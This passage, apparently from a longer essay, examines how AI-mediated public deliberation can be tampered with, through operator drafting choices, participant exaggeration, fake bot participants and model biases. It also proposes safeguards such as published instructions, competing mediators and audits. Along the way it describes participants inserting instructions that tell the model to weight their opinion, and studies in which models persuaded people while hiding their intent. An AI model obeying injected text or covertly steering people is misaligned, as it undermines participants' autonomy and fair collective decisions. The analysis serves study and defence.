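| Irish abortion assembly | Government will respond to each recommendation | No industry or large group of payers | Referendum and new law |
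| French climate convention | President will pass on the proposals unfiltered | Drivers and several industries, some heavily | 18 of 149 proposals as written |
| vTaiwan on Uber | Officials will take points of agreement into talks | Mostly Uber and its drivers | New taxi rules, which Uber took years to follow |

All four had some kind of promise, so a promise alone cannot explain the differences. In *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, a review for the National Civic League, an American non-profit, Leighninger (2026) reports that one of the more consistent findings across many comparisons is that processes are more likely to affect policy when officials have pledged in advance to vote on the recommendations or respond publicly by a set date. Leighninger adds that this is not a hard rule. The pledge also may not be the cause, since officials who already want to act are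 more willing to make one. Texas helps with this problem because the law required the utilities to consult, and they did not expect the answer they got.

Cost seems to matter at least as much. Joan Font and colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spain, in a 2018 study that Peixoto cites on cherry-picking. Proposals were less likely to be carried out if they were expensive, challenged existing policy or had little support inside the local government. The quality of the process helped, but not enough to outweigh these factors. Leighninger similarly reports that technically excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that are not carried out, and that large, contested questions take longer and meet more resistance than narrow ones.

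Officials most readily carry out recommendations that require little of anyone powerful. That works against groups with a bargaining problem, whose disputes are hard to settle because somebody has to give up a lot.

Leighninger's other lessons concern people who did not take part. Elected officials answer to all their voters, so a recommendation needs many residents who have at least followed the process and care about the outcome. Citizens can make up their minds in a few months, while a legislature may take years, and by then the public has lost interest. The Dallas voters' fading opinions suggest this is a real danger.

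Making the process permanent helps with both. In Oregon, a panel of citizens studies a measure that will be on the ballot and writes a statement about it for the voters. The panel does not need a promise from any politician, and voters get its advice just before they decide. In Chicago's 49th Ward, residents vote each year on how to spend part of the ward's budget, so there is already money for what they choose. These arrangements do not give participants much power, but they do connect them to people who are about to use theirs.

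Leighninger also advises participants to consider what businesses, community groups and they themselves could do, as well as what the government should do. That makes sense for the dike village, because ten households that agree can pay the contractor. It would help less with the mackerel, because even if crews from all six coastal states met, studied the advice and agreed on shares, they would then have to take the agreement to their six governments, none of which has promised to reply.

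## How AI mediation can be manipulated

If governments promised to act on the results of AI-mediated deliberation, more people would have a reason to tamper with it. The operator can steer the system, participants can exaggerate, and outsiders can create fake participants. The model can also skew the result without anyone intending it.

### Operators who set the aims

Even an honest operator has to choose the model, write its instructions and decide what counts as a good result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's argument that these choices build in a view of what deliberation is for. For example, designing a system to maximise endorsement makes agreement the goal.

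A dishonest operator has the most power at the drafting stage. In the dike village's vote, statement C, which asked only for "a fair way to share the cost", beat both A (equal shares) and B (lowland households pay more). If a lowland landowner runs the system and deletes C before anyone sees it, the households choose between A and B, and A wins by three to two. Everyone has voted honestly, and a recount would confirm the result. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) raises a similar objection to the Habermas Machine, which uses a fair procedure to vote on statements but not to generate them.

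There seems to be no experiment on operators who secretly rig a mediator, but there is a good one on a rigged shopping assistant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others chatted with one of five leading language models.

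| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that showed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

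Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so persuasion had a large effect and the order of the books had little. All five models steered people about equally well. When the chat tried to persuade people without labels, only 22% noticed any bias. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who preferred the book they had chosen to a dollar fell by only about five percentage points.

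People probably care less about which free e-book they get than about 600 euros, so a household deciding whether to pay for a dike should be harder to steer than the readers were. But a resident choosing among several drafts that all sound fair may be about as easy to steer. The selfish advisers in the flood game caused harm through the same kind of instruction.

### Participants who exaggerate

Suppose a program asks all ten households what each upland household should pay, and proposes the average. The five upland households answer zero and the five lowland ones answer 240 euros, so the program proposes 120. If the lowland households claim to want 400, the average rises to 200. If the upland households then demand that the village pay them 160 each, it falls back to 120.

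*Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) derives a general version of this result for people who know that a platform will merge their opinions. The distortion depends on the covariance between people's opinions and how far they can misreport them. Exaggeration therefore cancels out when all sides do it equally, but when one side exaggerates more, the result shifts toward that side and away from those who answer honestly.

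Rankings are harder to exploit than averages, but a participant in the Habermas Machine can still try to mislead the model that predicts the rankings. Suppose the two lowland households write as if they disliked C even more than B. B then beats C by four to one, while A still beats B and C still beats A, each by three to two. The Schulze method ties A and B, so instead of C, their second choice, the lowland households get an even chance of A, their favourite, or B, their last choice. If the two upland households instead pretend to prefer A to C, A beats both rivals, and they get their last choice.

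Participants also write their opinions before seeing any drafts, so they have to guess which lie would help. But an opinion influences both what the model writes and how it predicts the vote. Participants could also include a sentence telling the model to give their opinion extra weight, because the model reads opinions and instructions as the same kind of text. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that strategically written texts can shift AI consensus statements, and that defences reduce the shift. Where money is at stake, exaggeration adds to the problem of hidden interests, which limits any mediator.

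### Fake participants

In October 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping. The health department received 118,756 responses and identified 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all the bots opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but with the bots removed, 79.6% supported them.

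The attack was crude. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the bots only ticked multiple-choice boxes and often sent many identical responses from a few internet addresses. The department discarded these responses, and the ban went ahead. The study could not establish who had sent them. The Guardian called them AI bots, but the study does not identify the technology, and a short ordinary program could have done the same. A language model could write 90,000 different letters, which would be much harder to spot.

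Until September 2026, the US government's website for comments on proposed regulations made it easy to inflate the public total. It asked anyone who attached a file how many people it represented, and added the answer to the count. Marcum and Haddad tested this on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to grant rules that had actually received about 164,000. The government removed the question two months after Marcum and Haddad published their test, though they don't know whether the test was the reason.

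Inflating the number of comments can influence US agencies because, according to research cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), they respond to the number of comments as well as to their content.

Platforms that reward agreement between groups have a different weakness, because an attacker only has to add enough fake accounts to the smallest group. In the earlier example, 80 villagers lived on low ground and 20 up the slope. Four people on the slope supported "The village should build the dike this year", and twelve supported "Nobody should pay more than the dike is worth to them". If nine fake slope residents backed the first statement and opposed the second, the first would win by 13 to 12 out of 29. In an ordinary poll of 100 people, overturning a lead of 60 to 20 would take 41 fakes. The nine would have to vote like slope residents on everything else, or the software would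 put them in the wrong group, but an AI system could easily imitate that pattern.

Fake participants in discussions are also becoming practical. *CHORUS* (2026) describes AI personas that debate on a participation platform, and 30 evaluators gave encouraging ratings for realism. The personas are meant for testing and demonstrating such platforms, but someone could also use them to fill a real consultation. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group.

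An agency could also use AI personas openly to save the cost of recruiting people. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested this idea with 526 personas and 72 questions from America in One Room, the deliberative poll in Dallas. No model's personas changed their views in the way the real participants had. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which examines personas that speak for people missing from a discussion, warns that organisations may make less effort to recruit those people.

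### The model's own leanings

*DOCKET* (2026) compares the points that language models make about proposed US regulations with those that people make in public comments. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of the human ones. Claims from personal experience made up 0.8% of the models' output and 5.8% of the people's. The models agreed most with government and industry, whose comments are also procedural. When commenting on a proposed fishing closure, such a model might question the agency's legal basis but omit the experience of a skipper who lost a boat in the last closure.

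Models also lose minority views when they summarise. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 3,000 Americans wrote opinions on ten questions and 4,500 others judged AI summaries of them. The researchers trained a scoring program on these judgments and applied it to 18 language models, whose summaries consistently under-represented minority positions. The order of the opinions also affected the results. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes the same risk in parliament, where a model may leave out speakers because of when they spoke rather than what they said.

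The Habermas Machine did better, giving minorities at least their proportional influence. But it worked from only about five opinions at a time, and people whose views it misrepresented could submit critiques. A model summarizing thousands of comments usually has neither advantage.

A shared AI adviser could also nudge a whole group in one direction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people's choices moved closer together after they discussed 30 kinds of decision with an AI system. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the advice to drive choices further apart, because chatbots tend to flatter. This convergence might help a village choose between two good routes for a dike. It would be worse in a dispute over shares, where people could mistake the model's influence for their own agreement.

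### Persuasion outside the laboratory games

In trials published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots changed political opinions mostly by packing the conversation with factual claims. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

It is less clear whether AI persuades better than other methods. The title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) states that it does, but Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, found no such advantage. In an experiment with 838 Americans, a chatbot, paid human persuaders and a fixed text each reduced polarisation over immigration by about ten percentage points. In another experiment, a chatbot's effect on support for Ukraine was still present a month later. Walter points out that partisans or hostile governments could use the same methods to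 manipulate people.

The 2026 petition trials measured donations and effort as well as signatures. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. Those who had talked with the persuader donated eight pence more of this bonus on average and were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition. They also clicked a button slightly more often to raise money for the organisation behind the petition, though the effect on clicking depended on a single petition about child poverty.

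The chatbot versions that people said they learned more from also changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not get more signatures. A regulator who tested chatbots only by surveying opinions could therefore approve the one best at getting people to act. However, participants were paid to talk to the chatbot for about seven minutes, and most people who come across a political chatbot would probably close it sooner.

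### An adviser that uses guilt

A tool that gets people to contribute has to influence them, but much political influence is not considered manipulation. *Artificial Influence* (2023) observes that people know and accept that candidates will try to persuade them. The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulative techniques, so regulators have to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

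Suppose the village that builds its dike bit by bit gives each household an AI adviser. When a household hesitates, the adviser says, "Think of your neighbours' children carrying their wet beds outside. Could you look at them?" *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), a study in which people rated how manipulative AI answers were, counts language as manipulation if it is deliberately designed to influence decisions by triggering emotions. The adviser's appeal clearly meets this definition, but so does almost every charity appeal. Four narrower tests may be more useful.

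**Disclosure.** The adviser could begin by telling the household that the village council runs it and wants everyone to pay. This is a minimum requirement, but meeting it proves little, because people can know that someone is trying to influence them and still feel guilty. Most readers who saw the "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book.

The households could consent to being pressed by the adviser through a vote, much as people pay a trainer to shout at them. This is a strong defence, since each household has a good reason to want the other nine pressed and may accept the same treatment in return. But if the vote is nine to one, the tenth household has not consented. The village could also tax that household without its consent, but a tax is openly compulsory and applies to everyone, whereas guilt raises money only from people with a tender conscience.

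**Truthful claims.** The adviser may say that a household that keeps its 600 euros costs its neighbours 900 euros of protection, because that is true. It may not say that the dike will fail without this payment, or that all the neighbours have paid if it doesn't know this. The list of manipulative techniques also includes false claims of wide agreement and leaving out facts that would change the decision, such as that paying will leave the household 500 euros worse off. An adviser that had to mention this would probably raise less money. This test is the easiest to check, because an auditor can compare a transcript with the facts.

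A household that would feel ashamed to shelter behind its neighbours' dike without paying already wants to pay if at least six others do, so an adviser that reminds it of this helps it do what it wants. But if only three neighbours are paying, the household would lose 200 euros by joining in, and an adviser that serves its goals would tell it to wait. A household that cares only about money loses by paying whatever the others do, so an adviser that uses guilt to persuade it works against its goals.

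The same adviser can therefore pass the last test in an assurance problem and fail it in a free-rider problem. Its defenders can reply that if it sways all ten households, each gains 400 euros, including the selfish one. That is a good argument for a rule that binds everyone, but a weaker one for swaying a single household in private, because that household pays even if the adviser fails to sway the others.

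The petition trials suggest that an organisation may not need to use guilt. Of the eight strategies tested, the closest to guilt was anticipated regret, in which the chatbot led people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act. It raised signing by 16 to 21 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21 points. Planning mostly helps people who already want to act, as many members of the groups in question do. All eight strategies failed the disclosure test because Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to hide their persuasive intent and revealed it only afterwards. Nobody knows how well the strategies would have worked if the models had disclosed that intent from the start.

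### Safeguards

Labels alone are a weak safeguard. In the bookshop, the warning and labels together cut the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect of persuasion fell more when models had to hide their intent. Those models beat the search page by 18 points, compared with 39 points for models that persuaded freely. A safeguard that makes blatant steering risky could therefore remove about half of the effect of steering, even if it never catches subtle steering.

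Publishing the mediator's instructions could create that risk. An instruction to delete statements like C would be hard to defend in public. But somebody has to confirm that the operator is using the published instructions and cannot change them later, as the owner of a delegate can. Publishing the instructions also doesn't reveal leanings that come from the model's training.

Competing mediators could protect the village from a dishonest operator. If the lowland landowner's system deletes C, one run by the upland households can put it back, and everyone can vote on both drafts. Having different operators matters more than having different models, because all five models in the bookshop followed the sponsor's instructions about equally well. If the models share a lean towards procedural language, competition would not remove it. Nobody seems to have tested competing mediators on a real dispute.

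Participants can also make the final choice, as they do in the Habermas Machine, which limits the damage from wrong predictions. A stronger safeguard would let any participant veto a statement that misrepresents them. A veto over the wording seems safe, but one over the outcome would let any household hold out for a better share. Neither the final choice nor a veto helps with an option that was never offered, because there are practically endless possible statements, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out, and nobody can look through them all.

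*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes avoiding the drafting problem by using AI to find agreement among statements people wrote, but never to write the agreement itself. It cites an experiment in which accurate charts of public opinion increased both agreement across party lines and willingness to take collective action. This result is encouraging for groups whose members wrongly think they are alone. The operator still chooses which statements to show, but participants can check the list against what they wrote.

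Identity checks are the obvious defence against fake participants, but they also keep out some real people, as a researcher at the think tank Demos pointed out after the vaping study. Deliberative polls mostly avoid fake participants because the organisers choose whom to invite. Binding pledges are fairly safe too, because a fake household does no harm if it pays the notary the 600 euros.

Independent audits have the best record, since outsiders exposed the inflated comment counts and the weak summaries. But auditors depend on access, and when researchers studying the vaping consultation asked for all the responses, the health department refused on grounds of cost. It also withheld the technical data they needed to check how it had identified the bots. Auditors can't simply hand the work to another AI system either. When ordinary language models judged the summaries of public opinion, the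 correlation between their scores and human ratings never exceeded 0.4, and a model trained specially for the task reached only about 0.48. A good audit of a mediator would therefore need human judges, the mediator's full logs, and a record of what participants did afterwards as well as what they said they thought.
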